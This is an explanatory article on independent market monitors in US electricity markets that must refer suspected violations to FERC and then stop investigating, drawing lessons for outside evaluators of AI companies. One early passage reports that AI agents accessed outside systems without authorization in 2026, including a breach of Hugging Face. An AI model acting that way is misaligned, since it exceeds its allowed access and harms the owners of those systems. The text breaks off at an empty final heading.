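# Independent Monitors That Refer AI Incidents to a Regulator Instead of Investigating Them

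## What a referral-only monitor is and where the model comes from

A referral-only monitor is a person, firm or office that watches an industry closely and must report suspected problems to a public authority, but may not investigate them itself unless that authority directs it to. Its report, called a referral, is a formal notice that something may need investigation or a change of rules. The fullest working example is the market monitor in United States electricity markets, which refers matters to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the federal regulator of wholesale electricity and interstate gas. A federal regulation, 18 CFR 35.28(g)(3), sets out the market monitor's duties.

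Oversight covers at least four tasks. Watching means collecting data on an industry and noticing when something looks wrong. Referring means judging that a matter deserves official attention and passing it on with the evidence. Investigating means demanding documents, questioning people and working out what happened and who is responsible. Punishing means imposing a sanction, such as a fine or an order to repay. One body can do all four, as a tax authority more or less does. A referral-only monitor watches and refers. It never punishes, and it investigates only when the regulator instructs it to.

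One example is the California grid's monitor, the Department of Market Monitoring. Its director, Hildebrandt, writes in *ISO Department of Market Monitoring plays an important – and required – role* that staff refer conduct that may break market rules to FERC's Office of Enforcement. The department cannot sanction anyone itself, but FERC can take back the profits and add penalties.

The hardest boundary to draw between these tasks is the one between watching and investigating, because a monitor that notices an odd price has to look into it a little before it knows whether there is anything to refer. Under the electricity regulation, once the monitor has enough credible information to justify an investigation, it must refer the matter and stop looking into it.

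The same division of labor became a practical question for artificial intelligence in 2026. AI companies' agents, systems that carry out computer tasks with little human direction, accessed outside systems without authorization. The most prominent case was the July breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. AI developers have also promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. Promising access does not settle whom these evaluators report to or whether they should keep investigating once they suspect something.

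### Why an electricity market needs a watcher

The local utilities that deliver electricity to homes and businesses often buy it from other companies. The bulk trade between companies that generate power and companies that resell it is called the wholesale market, and FERC must ensure that its rates are just and reasonable. In large parts of the country, a grid operator, called an independent system operator (ISO) or a regional transmission organization (RTO), runs both the power grid and the wholesale market in its region. FERC's definition, as quoted in a review by NARUC, the association of state utility regulators, requires an RTO to be independent of everyone who generates or markets power. FERC's *Wholesale Competition in Regions With Organized Electric Markets* (2009) lists six grid operators with organized markets: PJM Interconnection in the mid-Atlantic states, the operators for New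 York, New England, the Midwest and California, and the Southwest Power Pool.

These markets work as auctions, some held a day ahead and some close to real time. Power plants offer quantities of electricity at a price, and the grid operator accepts the cheapest offers until supply meets demand. In the simplest case, the last accepted offer sets the price for every seller. Real auctions are more complicated because transmission lines have limits, prices differ from place to place, and the operator must keep plants in reserve.

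A made-up example shows what can go wrong. Suppose buyers need 250 megawatts for an hour, and four plants of 100 megawatts each offer power at their running costs of $20, $30, $50 and $200 per megawatt-hour. The operator takes everything from the $20 and $30 plants and half the output of the $50 plant, so the price is $50. Now suppose one company owns the $20 and $50 plants and reports the $20 plant as broken. The operator has to use the $200 plant, and the price for everyone becomes $200. The company sells less power, but its profit for the hour rises from $3,000 to $15,000. Buyers pay $50,000 instead of $12,500.

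Nobody can tell from the price alone whether a plant really broke down or its owner just found it convenient to say so. Checking requires the plant's outage history, its past offers, a list of what else its owner controls, and the state of the transmission lines at that hour. Outsiders get only some of this information, and they get it late. Under the regulation in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), grid operators normally have up to three months to publish offers and bids, and they must mask the bidders' identities. FERC kept the masking requirement because bids reveal trading strategies, which are valuable trade secrets. The market monitor, by contrast, has complete access to the grid operator's databases of market information.

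Bad rules are another reason to monitor a market continuously. FERC's *Policy Statement on Market Monitoring Units* (2005) warned that a flaw in a market's design can reward the wrong behavior and go unnoticed for many months or years. An auditor who visits once a year could easily miss it. Every grid operator that FERC approves must therefore have a market monitor, which the regulation calls a Market Monitoring Unit. The monitor may be a department of the grid operator, an outside firm under contract, or a combination of the two. It watches both the companies that trade in the market and the grid operator that runs it.

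### From Order No. 2000 to Order No. 719-A

In 1996 FERC opened the country's transmission lines to competing sellers, and by the end of 1998 it had conditionally approved five independent system operators, including California's. CEER's *Marketing Monitoring of USA Energy Markets*, a set of slides by a FERC official from November 2008, traces market monitoring to those years, when the markets began. FERC issued Order No. 2000, titled *Regional Transmission Organizations* (1999), on December 20, 1999. As FERC (2000) restated on rehearing, the order aimed to have all the nation's transmission owners place their lines under the control of a regional organization, though joining was voluntary. According to the slides, the order also covered the need for market monitoring and the policies to govern it.

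So the idea had been written down before the California electricity crisis of 2000–01, when wholesale prices rose many times over, rolling blackouts hit the state and its largest utility filed for bankruptcy. According to the 2008 slides, the crisis made monitoring more important to the regulator. A 2003 announcement of a FERC white paper on market design linked the crisis to flaws in the market. Rules that rewarded harmful behavior were a problem in addition to any misconduct.

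FERC then decided who should handle which offenses. In 2003 it adopted six Market Behavior Rules, on matters such as manipulation, communications and record-keeping. It let grid operators handle a breach themselves only if the offense was objectively identifiable and the operator's tariff (the rulebook it files with FERC) already set the penalty, with a right of appeal to FERC. FERC kept the cases that called for judgment because it has the statutory responsibility to decide a case that raises a policy issue, or one where objective criteria can't settle whether a violation occurred. A private monitor does not have that responsibility, however expert it is. But the monitor would often be the first to see such cases, so FERC's staff undertook to develop triggers for referring them.

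FERC's policy statement of May 27, 2005 set out the triggers for referral. Its appendix contained five protocols, covering when to refer, in what form, to whom, with what contents, and what the monitor may do afterwards. They already included the instruction to refer and then desist from independent action. But a policy statement is guidance, and the monitor was not yet limited to watching and referring. FERC listed four tasks for it, including helping the grid operator administer the tariff. FERC had also accepted that monitors could charge certain fixed penalties for objective violations, as long as the company could appeal.

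Order No. 719, of October 17, 2008, turned the guidance into binding regulation and changed it. Market monitors could no longer help administer the tariff. They now had to refer design flaws to FERC, under a separate protocol from the one for suspected violations. The 2005 statement had asked them to report the behavior of market participants, and the order added the behavior of the grid operator.

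FERC also restricted the monitor's role in mitigation, the correction of offers or prices when a seller appears to be exploiting market power. Groups of industrial electricity customers objected that FERC had weakened monitoring when it meant to strengthen it. Pennsylvania's utility regulator added that monitors have no room for bias because mitigation follows objective criteria in the tariff. FERC replied in its rehearing order that a monitor that intervenes in a market must later evaluate its own interventions when it reports on the market's health, and that people tend to judge their own actions favorably. It also argued that mitigation would be fully automatable if the criteria left no room for judgment, which it said was not the case.

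That argument about incentives is sound, though FERC did not base it on recorded cases of monitors abusing the power. FERC also applied it only in part. A grid operator may still let its monitor carry out retrospective mitigation, and if it has both an internal and an external monitor, the internal one may also mitigate prospectively while the external one checks the work. The market monitor is slightly more than a referral-only monitor, since it can retain some influence over market outcomes. But once it has referred a suspected violation, it cannot investigate the matter on its own initiative.

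The rehearing order, No. 719-A of July 16, 2009, otherwise kept the 2008 design. It added that monitors should use judgment about what to refer and, when in doubt, call FERC's staff to discuss the matter. FERC's *Major Orders* lists one more order, No. 719-B of December 2009, in which the commission again denied rehearing and added a clarification.

### What counts as a Market Violation

A market monitor's duty to refer misconduct turns on one defined term. A Market Violation, under the regulation, is any of the following:

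- a violation of a tariff
- a violation of an order, rule or regulation that FERC has approved
- market manipulation
- "inappropriate dispatch that creates substantial concerns regarding unnecessary market inefficiencies"

In dispatch, the grid operator tells power plants when to run and how much to produce, so the item on dispatch means the definition covers the operator's own conduct. It is also the only item that depends on a bad result. A grid operator that runs expensive plants without good reason could commit a Market Violation even if nobody can identify a rule it broke.

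The 2005 definition was narrower. It covered breaches of the Market Behavior Rules, including manipulation, and the tariff violations that FERC had not left to the grid operators to resolve. Neither definition covers a company that profits from a badly written rule while obeying it. In that case, the monitor refers the design flaw, a defect that permits harm even when nobody breaks a rule, instead of the company.

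### The three core functions

The regulation gives every market monitor three core functions:

1. Evaluating rules. The monitor assesses existing and proposed market rules and recommends changes to the grid operator, to FERC's staff and to others with an interest, such as state regulators and market participants. It may not put its own proposed design into effect.
2. Reporting on performance. The monitor reviews how the wholesale market is working and reports at least every quarter to the same range of readers, with a more comprehensive report on the state of the market each year.
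3. Notifying enforcement staff. The monitor identifies behavior that may require investigation, whether by a market participant or by the grid operator, and tells FERC's Office of Enforcement. Suspected Market Violations are the main case, but the duty does not end with them.

When FERC proposed these functions, all but two of the parties that commented on them supported them. ISO New England wanted to add a fourth, regular daily monitoring of the market, arguing that timely information would give context for judging particular conduct and speed the detection of manipulation. The final regulation does not list monitoring as a separate function. It defines the job by what the monitor must produce: recommendations, reports and notices to enforcement staff.

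In practice the functions overlap. Hildebrandt describes staff who join working groups while a rule change is being discussed, and who try to improve the market's design so that it removes opportunities for manipulation before anyone uses them. A monitor that succeeds at this will have fewer violations to refer, so few referrals are weak evidence that it is failing to watch.

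## How a monitor is kept independent and given access

A monitor may also send few referrals because someone has pressed it to keep quiet. Companies that trade in the market profit when the monitor overlooks their conduct. The grid operator funds the monitor and also has reason to press it, because the monitor publicly criticizes the operator's rules and decisions. The safeguards in 18 CFR 35.28(g)(3) correspond fairly closely to these two sources of pressure. Paragraph (i) governs the monitor's relations with the grid operator, and paragraph (vi) contains ethics rules aimed mostly at pressure from traders.

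FERC orders each grid operator to put these safeguards in its tariff, rather than imposing them on the monitor directly. The core provisions must be in a single section that opens with a mission statement. The operator therefore writes the rules that protect the monitor from the operator, and FERC approves them. The most important recent dispute about a monitor's role was decided on the exact wording of one such tariff.

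### Data, reports and the board

Federal regulations in the eCFR require a grid operator to give its monitor access to market data, resources and personnel, and complete access to its databases of market information. Without this access, an operator embarrassed by its own dispatch decisions might hand over the power plants' offers but withhold the instructions it sent them. Complete access also means the monitor doesn't have to reveal what it suspects by asking for a particular record. Potomac Economics, the outside firm that monitors the Midwest's grid operator, receives data continuously, according to its *Midcontinent ISO*.

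The right covers the operator's databases but not the traders' own files. A monitor can see that a plant went offline and work out how much its owner gained, but the regulation gives it no right to read what the owner's staff wrote to each other at the time.

The monitor also has exclusive control of any data it creates, including datasets it makes by rearranging the operator's own data. Suppose an analyst matches three years of outages against a list of who owns which plants. The monitor controls the combined dataset even though all the data came from the operator, and the operator cannot edit it, delete it or release only part of it. This matters most when the monitor sits inside the operator, where colleagues could otherwise treat its work as company property.

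The monitor must report to the non-management members of the operator's board of directors, or to an independent committee of the board. A critical report first embarrasses the executives who run the market. If the monitor answered to them, they could set its priorities or hold back a finding until it no longer mattered. The regulation makes an exception only when an operator has both an internal and an external monitor. The internal one may then report to management, provided it carries out none of the three core functions.

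Finally, the operator may not dictate the monitor's conclusions in discussions before a report is written, or alter the report once it is finished. The operator can still disagree publicly. These bans do not determine which subjects the monitor may study.

### Conflicts of interest

A monitor and its employees may not have a material affiliation with any market participant or serve as an officer, employee or partner of one. They may not hold a material financial interest in one, with possible exceptions for mutual funds and investments that the employee does not direct. They also may not trade in the market. These rules stop them from profiting from prices they are supposed to police and from using confidential bids for their own benefit. A separate rule forbids gifts of more than trivial value from market participants.

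Only the grid operator that retains or employs the monitor may pay it for expert testimony or other commercial services connected with that operator or its markets. Without this rule, a power company could hire the monitor as its witness in a rate case, and the monitor would be judging its own client's bids a month later.

An employee who looks for a job with a market participant must tell a supervisor and withdraw from any matter that would affect that company's finances. This is meant to stop analysts from going easy on a future employer. The rule is mild. It requires no waiting period before the analyst starts the new job, and it does not apply to an employee who hopes for a job in the grid operator's management.

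That gap is typical of the ethics rules, which cover the traders in some detail and the operator hardly at all, although the monitor watches both. The rule on outside pay even makes the operator the monitor's only permitted customer for that kind of work.

### The operator pays

The *Report of the Judicial Review Committee* (2006) observed that market monitors are private parties whom FERC neither employs nor pays. The grid operator always pays the monitor, through salaries if the monitor is one of its departments or fees if it is an outside firm, and recovers the cost from its customers. The customers' money therefore passes through the organization being monitored. A regulator could instead collect the money and pay the monitor directly. FERC's regulation does not do this, but it is also an option for AI companies' outside evaluators.

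FERC's general rule also sets no minimum budget, contract length or conditions for dismissal, though an operator's tariff may add such protections. An operator can therefore obey every rule on access and reporting and still decide how many analysts the monitor can afford.

### Internal, external and hybrid monitors

FERC lets each operator choose where to put its monitor. Western Resource Advocates' *Independent Market Monitoring* (2024), a briefing from an environmental group, lists the operators' choices as of January 2024. The list includes ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid and is largely outside FERC's jurisdiction.

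| Structure | Grid operator | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | California ISO | Department of Market Monitoring |
| Internal | Southwest Power Pool | Market Monitoring Unit |
| External | PJM Interconnection | Monitoring Analytics |
| External | Midcontinent ISO (MISO) | Potomac Economics |
| External | New York ISO | Potomac Economics |
| External | ERCOT | Potomac Economics |
| Hybrid | ISO New England | Internal Market Monitor and Potomac Economics |

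California is an example of how far an operator can separate an internal monitor from the rest of its organization. *Market Oversight and Data Access*, a draft chapter of a plan for a new regional organization in the West, describes the current arrangement. The monitoring department is a business unit of the grid operator, but it reports to the board and can contact any board member whenever it thinks this necessary. It may hire its own lawyers, or use the operator's when there is no potential conflict of interest. An oversight committee with at least two board members approves the department's budget and significant hires, and the department's director manages daily operations within that budget. A separate panel of at least three outside experts can comment on the department's analyses, though the operator's chief executive nominates the panel's members.

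The draft would have the department report to the new organization's board as well, and would inform both boards of market-related referrals to FERC. The stated reason is transparency. But a market monitor can refer the operator as well as a trader, and the proposal might then warn an organization's board that the organization itself could be investigated.

An internal monitor can talk to the operator's engineers every day and hear about rule changes early, but its staff depend on the operator for their salaries and work among the people whose decisions they criticize. An external monitor has its own employees and management, so the operator cannot reassign an analyst whose findings it dislikes. However, the monitor depends on a contract that can expire and on invoices that the operator can dispute. Potomac Economics works for four of the seven operators in the table. Its clients may talk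 to each other, but a firm with four clients can survive losing a client more easily than a firm with only one.

In a hybrid, each monitor can catch what the other misses, and an operator that wants to suppress a finding has to silence both monitors. Western Resource Advocates recommended a hybrid for at least the first three years of any new western market, arguing that several perspectives would improve the monitors' recommendations. That is plausible, but the briefing does not compare results under the three structures.

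### Accusations at PJM and the Southwest Power Pool

In 2007, when PJM's monitor was still an internal unit, its head, Joseph Bowring, alleged at a FERC technical conference that PJM had tried to muzzle the unit. *Lessons Unlearned*, a special report by the trade publication RTO Insider, says the accusation shook PJM "to its roots." The unit left PJM in 2008 and became Monitoring Analytics, an outside firm that Bowring heads. In October of that year, FERC issued Order No. 719, which bans altering monitors' reports and dictating their conclusions.

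PJM's monitor still faced pressure after it moved outside PJM, and not all of it came from PJM's management. In 2025, FERC Chairman Mark Christie, who had spent 17 years as a state regulator in PJM's region, recalled that special interests had wanted the monitor "muzzled or fired." He wrote that state regulators and consumer advocates had consistently defended it, though he had often disagreed with its conclusions.

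The dispute at the Southwest Power Pool is more troubling for the regulation because it arose after Order No. 719. Two former members of the internal monitoring unit say that the operator interfered with the unit's autonomy and fired them for raising concerns. RTO Insider also found that for years the unit had generally filed testimony with FERC only as part of the operator's own filings. A monitor that files testimony only this way can hardly contradict the operator, even if nobody edits it. FERC spent 13 months on an inquiry into the unit's independence and effectively ended it without interviewing Joshua W. Martin III of the Oversight Committee.

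These accusations come from people in conflict with their employers and do not establish that either operator interfered. But an inquiry that skipped an obvious witness does not clear the operator either. RTO Insider's *Order 719* traced the former monitors' concerns partly to compromises FERC made in the order when it balanced the monitor's independence against the operator's autonomy. The regulation partly supports this explanation, since it lets an operator keep its monitor as a department and does not specify when the operator may dismiss the staff.

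### MISO's attempt to narrow its monitor's job

The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO) runs the grid across 15 states in the Midwest and South. In December 2024 its board approved Tranche 2.1, a set of long-range transmission projects estimated to cost $21.8 billion. Potomac Economics had been evaluating the planning behind the projects since 2023 and had concluded they would probably cost more than they were worth.

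Potomac Economics' *Motion to Intervene and Comments of the MISO Independent Market Monitor* (2025) criticizes MISO's forecast for including 235 gigawatts of new renewable plants by 2042, when its members' plans contained 55. Part of that gap opened later, because the members cut their planned renewables by 47 percent between the 2024 and 2025 surveys. Before that cut, their plans would have come to about 104 gigawatts, still less than half of MISO's figure.

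Potomac's second objection was to MISO's method. A cost-benefit analysis should compare a future with the new lines to one without them, but MISO assumed that new power plants would be built in the same places either way. Potomac argued that without the lines, prices would lead developers to build closer to customers, and much of the congestion the lines were meant to relieve would never appear. Transmission concerned Potomac as a market monitor because, in its view, uneconomic lines discourage private investment in plants and batteries that could solve the same problem more cheaply.

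In February 2025 the Markets Committee of MISO's board told the grid operator to ask FERC whether its monitor, Potomac, should have any role in transmission planning. The committee also told Potomac that it would not be paid for future work on the subject until the committee acted further or FERC settled the matter. MISO filed its petition on May 7. S&P Global's *Responses vary on MISO's petition on watchdog role in transmission planning* (2025) reports the arguments that followed.

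MISO contended that its tariff gave the monitor no role in transmission planning. The transmission owners, which stand to build and own such lines, agreed. They pointed out that no statute created the monitor, so it has only the tasks the tariff assigns. They objected to a private firm choosing its own extra work and billing MISO's customers for it. Americans for a Clean Energy Grid, a group that favors more transmission, feared that without a clear ruling the monitor's authority would keep expanding and interfere with MISO's planning.

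State regulators, consumer advocates, and the market monitors of PJM and New England took the other side. Mississippi's utility regulator said Potomac was commenting on assumptions that could lead to overinvestment, not planning transmission. A coalition of MISO's transmission customers said MISO would probably never have filed the petition if Potomac had praised the projects. According to Utility Dive, the Illinois attorney general's office argued that limiting a monitor to "solicited" work defeats the purpose of having one. The Organization of MISO States, which represents the region's state regulators, wanted the monitor to keep pointing out effects on the market without taking part in planning decisions.

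The Illinois argument is the strongest in the case, and it does not depend on whether MISO would have treated a friendlier monitor the same way, which nobody can prove. An organization that can decide which of its activities the monitor may examine can steer the monitor away from the worst ones. The worry about expanding the monitor's scope is also reasonable, because almost everything a grid operator does affects its markets in some way, and customers pay for each new line of inquiry.

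FERC rejected the petition on July 18, 2025, according to Global Transmission. Utility Dive reports that FERC found MISO's tariff "unambiguously" lets the monitor review actions that affect the competitiveness, efficiency and operation of MISO's markets and services, and that transmission planning is one of those actions. FERC decided what the monitor may examine, not whether Potomac was right about the $21.8 billion.

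Because the ruling interprets MISO's tariff, it does not guarantee the same scope to a monitor whose tariff is worded differently, and an operator could still ask FERC to approve narrower language. FERC Commissioner David Rosner, who voted for the ruling, wrote that the monitor should concentrate on the results of the planning process and their effect on markets. He did not want the order read as creating an independent transmission monitor, an office that FERC had considered at length in an earlier rulemaking without reaching consensus. He also called the case "essentially a contractual dispute" and regretted that the parties had not settled it themselves.

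Christie viewed the monitor's work more favorably, writing in praise that the job takes "courage and a willingness to put his job on the line." That requirement is also a concern, since it suggests that the system relies on a monitor who will risk losing the contract.

The case shows that an operator can put pressure on a monitor without changing its formal independence. MISO did this by refusing to pay for some of the monitor's work, and did not need to close a database, rewrite a report or place the monitor under an executive. The instruction not to pay came from a committee of the board, whose oversight is supposed to protect the monitor from management. Reporting to the board offers little protection when the board has approved the projects that the monitor criticizes. Potomac won, but for about five months it had notice that MISO would not pay for further work on the largest investment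 in dispute. A smaller firm, or one with no other clients, might have dropped the subject. RTO Insider's *FERC Sides with Market Monitor over MISO in Compensation Dispute* treated the case as a dispute about reimbursement, which is a fair description in practical terms.

On July 30, five state commissions filed a complaint asking FERC to strip Tranche 2.1 of its status as Multi-Value Projects, the category MISO had approved it under. Potomac Economics supported them in September, citing the July ruling as confirmation that the subject was part of its job. It went further than the complaint and asked FERC to make MISO revise the projects. It estimated that the projects would cost each Midwestern family more than $2,500 in present value.

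RTO Insider's *MISO Board Orders More Detail into Monitor's 2026 Budget* reported that MISO's board asked Potomac to explain its $10.6 million budget for 2026 in more detail before approving it. This may have been routine, since MISO was also trimming its own budget from nearly $450 million to a little under $431 million. But Potomac was then asking FERC to undo one of the board's largest decisions.

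A new group that says it represents electricity customers has also questioned Potomac's neutrality, asking about the firm's dealings with the state agencies behind the complaint, according to RTO Insider's *Markets Committee of the MISO Board of Directors*, a page of news summaries. Such contact is not improper in itself, since monitors already report to state commissions. But the ethics rules don't specify how closely a monitor may work with a commission that has brought a complaint against the operator before FERC.

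## Referring a suspected violation and then stopping

Under 18 CFR 35.28(g)(3)(iv), a market monitor must refer every suspected Market Violation to FERC, privately and in writing, as soon as it has enough credible information. It must then stop acting on the matter unless FERC asks for its help. When FERC enforced this duty to desist against PJM's monitor in 2006, state regulators and consumer advocates objected, and some of their objections still hold.

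### When the monitor must refer

The rule requires a monitor to make a referral whenever it has reason to believe that a Market Violation has occurred, so it may not overlook one because the sum is small or the company is usually cooperative. The monitor must also supply enough credible information to justify further investigation by FERC, but it does not have to be able to prove the violation.

FERC's rule does not define "sufficient" or "credible" and sets no minimum amount of money. In practice, the monitor has to judge whether the evidence would lead an investigator to open a case, which is much easier than judging whether the company is guilty.

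Until it has that much evidence, the monitor may inquire. The made-up company, for example, reported its $20 plant as broken so that its $50 plant could sell at $200. One convenient outage is a reason to look further, but power plants do break. The monitor can pull the plant's outage history from the grid operator's database, compare it with the hours when the company's other plant gained most, and ask the company what failed. If the company produces a dated repair invoice, there is probably nothing to refer. If ten outages in a year all fell in profitable hours and the company cannot name a failed part, the monitor has enough evidence to refer the case. It can leave FERC to find out who made the decision and what the staff wrote to each other.

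The monitor's power to demand answers is weak even at this stage. According to FERC's *Order on Rehearing and Compliance Filing* (2006), PJM's tariff at the time made it voluntary for companies to answer the monitor's requests for additional data. If a company refused to supply something essential, the monitor could petition FERC for an order. PJM's state regulators wanted compliance to be mandatory, but FERC declined, partly to protect companies from overbroad demands.

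A monitor with weaker evidence can still talk to FERC. The monitor's third core function is to notify enforcement staff of behavior that *may* require investigation, which is a lower standard than the one for a referral. In 2005, FERC also said that its referral protocols should not affect regular conversations between monitors and its staff.

### Terra-Gen: an inquiry before a referral

A settlement that FERC approved in April 2026 shows what an inquiry can look like. Terra-Gen, a renewable energy company, has batteries alongside wind power in California. The grid operator there buys a service called regulation down, in which a battery is kept ready to take power off the grid when the operator signals. Utility Dive reports that Terra-Gen sold this service a day ahead and then had to leave its equipment under the operator's automatic control.

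Charging a battery means buying power at the current price. FERC alleged that when prices were high, Terra-Gen claimed the batteries were out of order or took them off automatic control, but did neither when the operator wanted power from them. The operator billed Terra-Gen for being unavailable, but FERC calculated that the company still earned $681,007 from 262 hours of this conduct between July 2020 and April 2022, or about $2,600 an hour. A monitor can find patterns like outages that happen only when a battery is due to buy power from market data alone, without internal documents.

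McGuireWoods' *FERC Settlements Reflect Enforcement Focus on Generators’ Failure to Provide Value* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the sequence of events:

1. About June 2022, the California monitor contacted Terra-Gen with concerns about its failure to respond to regulation-down awards.
2. A vice president then allegedly told colleagues, including senior executives, in an email that "we did violate the tariff."
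3. In September 2022, Terra-Gen sent FERC a compliance report that it owed under an earlier settlement. The report did not disclose the violations.
4. The monitor referred the matter to FERC's enforcement office, which directed Terra-Gen to preserve its records.
5. Terra-Gen amended its report to say that it had learned of the monitor's inquiry since filing the original. Enforcement staff found this misleading.

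Terra-Gen agreed to pay a $4.95 million penalty and give up the $681,007. It admitted violating the tariff and FERC's duty of candor, but neither admitted nor denied manipulating the market.

The monitor's inquiry gave Terra-Gen a chance to explain itself before FERC became involved. It also warned executives that someone had noticed, months before FERC told them to keep their records. The warning led to an incriminating email, but a more careful company might have written nothing incriminating, or deleted records. At least three months passed between the inquiry and the referral. The dates alone don't show whether the monitor needed that time to gather enough information or had enough earlier and waited.

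### What the referral contains

A referral must be in writing, though the monitor may call ahead. The monitor addresses it to the director of FERC's Office of Enforcement and copies the director of the Office of Energy Market Regulation and the General Counsel. FERC requires seven items:

1. The name of each entity that allegedly committed the violation, with contact information if possible.
2. The dates or period of the violation, and whether the conduct is still going on.
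3. The specific rule, regulation or tariff provision at issue, or the nature of any inappropriate dispatch.
4. The specific acts or conduct that allegedly broke it.
5. The consequences for the market, including an estimate of the economic impact if the monitor knows it.
6. If the monitor suspects manipulation, a description of the alleged effect on market prices, conditions or rules.
7. Anything else the monitor considers relevant and helpful.

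Most of this draws on what a monitor knows best. For the false outage, it could calculate the price the auction would have set with the $20 plant running, and report that the outage raised the price from $50 to $200 and cost buyers an extra $37,500 for the hour. It does not have to describe what the company's staff intended, which usually takes internal documents to establish.

If a monitor cannot meet the third item by naming a broken rule or pointing to inappropriate dispatch, it may have found a design flaw instead, which goes to FERC under a separate protocol.

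### What the monitor may still do afterwards

The duty to desist applies only to the referred matter, so the monitor can still watch the company and look for the same kind of conduct elsewhere.

| Activity | Before the monitor has enough to refer | After the referral |
|---|---|---|
| Analyzing data to investigate the suspected violation | Allowed | Only if FERC or its staff expressly direct it |
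| Asking the company to explain the conduct | Allowed | Only if FERC or its staff expressly direct it |
| Watching for new instances, by the same company or others | Allowed | Allowed |
| Passing on related information that the monitor comes across | Allowed | Required |
| Answering FERC's questions about the matter | Allowed | Required |

After referring a matter to FERC, the monitor must pass on anything else it learns about it but may not seek out more information. Suppose an analyst preparing a quarterly report notices that the company with the false outage also bet on high prices for the same hours. The monitor must tell FERC but may not ask the company for its trading records.

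The exception for new instances makes the duty to stop less strict. Under FERC's rule, each repetition counts as a new Market Violation. If the monitor refers Monday's false outage and the company reports another on Thursday, the monitor can examine Thursday's outage and refer that too. The two would be hard to keep separate in practice, because any question to the company about Thursday's outage is likely to touch on Monday's. The rule doesn't resolve this, so a cautious monitor would call enforcement staff before contacting the company.

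### How PJM's monitor lost its demand letters

The 2005 protocols began to restrict PJM's monitor in practice the following year. Until then, the monitor could send demand letters and ask companies to "discontinue actions" that it believed violated the tariff. On April 3, 2006, PJM asked FERC to approve a new tariff that removed both powers and required the monitor to close its own investigation once it made a referral.

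FERC approved the change in its *Order Accepting Tariff Filing, Subject to Revisions* (July 2006) but objected to one sentence. PJM had proposed that after a referral the monitor "shall not directly question any Market Participant" about the specific occurrence. FERC thought someone could read this too narrowly and insisted on the 2005 wording, which bars any investigative steps unless FERC staff expressly direct them. PJM's version might have let the monitor keep analyzing data on the referred event or question the grid operator's control room about it, both of which the 2005 wording excludes.

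Consumer advocates from five states and the District of Columbia thought even PJM's version restricted the monitor too much. They argued that a monitor needs to question companies to recommend good rule changes, detect related violations and find out whether misconduct is continuing. They also wanted to keep the demand letters. FERC replied that the monitor could still report new violations, but that the Federal Power Act made FERC responsible for deciding whether a violation had occurred and what to do about it.

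Pennsylvania's utility regulator and the Organization of PJM States, which represents the region's state regulators, asked for a rehearing, calling the restriction excessive and counterproductive. FERC rejected their requests on December 5, 2006, but promised a conference on its wider monitoring policy. In March 2008, FERC's *Order Approving Uncontested Settlement and Denying Rehearing* (2008) accepted a settlement under which PJM would have an external monitor for an initial six-year term.

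The monitor could still ask companies questions before making a referral. PJM's tariff distinguished a notice, which alerts FERC to a possible problem, from a referral, which is based on sufficient credible information. FERC allowed the monitor to talk to companies after a notice because this helped the monitor understand their behavior. A company may hear much the same message in such a call as in a demand letter, as Terra-Gen's executives apparently did. But the company can disagree without defying an instruction from the monitor, which has no authority to rule on the tariff.

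### Keeping the referral private

The 2005 protocols did not require confidentiality. FERC added the requirement to PJM's tariff in July 2006, and the 2008 rule extended it to every market monitor. State regulators in PJM's region asked for at least a public notice that a referral existed. They argued that a referral is not an indictment and does not unduly threaten a company's reputation.

FERC answered that confidentiality encourages people to cooperate with investigations and protects those who turn out to be innocent. It therefore made both the existence and contents of a referral confidential unless it authorized disclosure. When state regulators raised the matter again in 2008, FERC added that publicity would make companies less willing to report their own violations, and that it could not vouch for each state's disclosure laws.

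The Midwest's state regulators gave a good reply to the point about self-reporting, arguing that a monitor makes a referral only because a company has failed to report itself. Publicity might still discourage other companies from coming forward, but the risk to innocent companies is the better reason for secrecy, because FERC deliberately lets monitors refer cases they cannot prove. The drawback is that customers, state regulators and others who might have been harmed by the conduct may not know there is anything to pursue.

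### From the 2005 protocols to the 2008 rule

FERC described the 2008 rule as codifying the earlier protocols, and much of the text is the same. The differences are small on paper:

| Point | 2005 protocols | 2008 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reason to believe that a violation "may have occurred" | Reason to believe that a violation "has occurred" |
| Possible subjects | Market participants | Market participants and the grid operator |
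| Confidentiality | Not mentioned | The referral must be non-public |
| Call ahead of the written referral | Allowed, but FERC would not act without the written version | Allowed, with no such statement |
| Time limit on FERC | 90 days to open an investigation into an alleged breach of the Market Behavior Rules | None in the rule |

Taken literally, "has occurred" sets a higher threshold for referral than "may have occurred." A monitor that thinks a violation is possible but unlikely had to refer it under the first version but might not have to under the second. The effect is probably small, because the monitor still needs only enough evidence to justify an investigation, and it must separately notify FERC of behavior that may require one. The wording would matter more in a system without that duty to notify, where a monitor could keep a possible violation to itself until it was fairly sure.

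The third item in the referral also changed, because the 2008 rule covers the grid operator. A monitor can now describe inappropriate dispatch without naming a violated tariff provision.

The 90-day limit came from FERC's order adopting the Market Behavior Rules. The period began when FERC learned of an alleged violation, so a monitor could start it by calling FERC's hotline or talking to enforcement staff. FERC asked the monitor to follow up with any written referral as soon as practicable, so that staff would have it before they had to decide. Under the 2008 rule, the monitor must act immediately, but FERC has no deadline for opening an investigation.

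### Why the monitor has to stop

FERC's main argument in the PJM case was that it could not delegate its responsibility for deciding on violations. That is a good reason to stop the monitor from deciding violations or imposing penalties, but a weaker reason to stop it from gathering facts, which FERC's staff may direct it to do after a referral. The duty to desist makes more sense as a way to keep FERC in control of the investigation.

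FERC also argued, more persuasively, that a continuing inquiry by the monitor might duplicate its own and place an undue burden on the company. A company facing two investigators might have to produce the same records twice, explain the same decision to people with different powers, and work out whose questions it has to answer. It also could not safely treat the monitor's questions as informal, because the monitor must pass on what it learns.

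A single investigation also puts less evidence at risk, although FERC did not make this argument in its December order. If the monitor kept asking questions, the company could work out what FERC already knew, and employees could agree on an explanation before FERC interviewed them. But the duty to desist protects evidence only after the referral, and Terra-Gen's executives had heard from the monitor months before FERC's preservation directive.

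Investigations would also take the monitor away from its other work. In Order No. 719, FERC refused to let state regulators ask monitors for information to support state enforcement cases. It said that, in its long experience, investigations take a great deal of time and resources, and that helping with them would leave monitors little capacity for their core functions. A monitor that spent two years pursuing one trader itself would likewise have less time to watch the others.

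These problems do not arise with the objectively identifiable breaches that grid operators may handle themselves. An operator can tell whether a meter reading arrived on time without investigating motives, for example. In 2008, FERC directed that the operator, not the monitor, deal with late fees, late outage reports and late meter data.

### What the duty to desist costs

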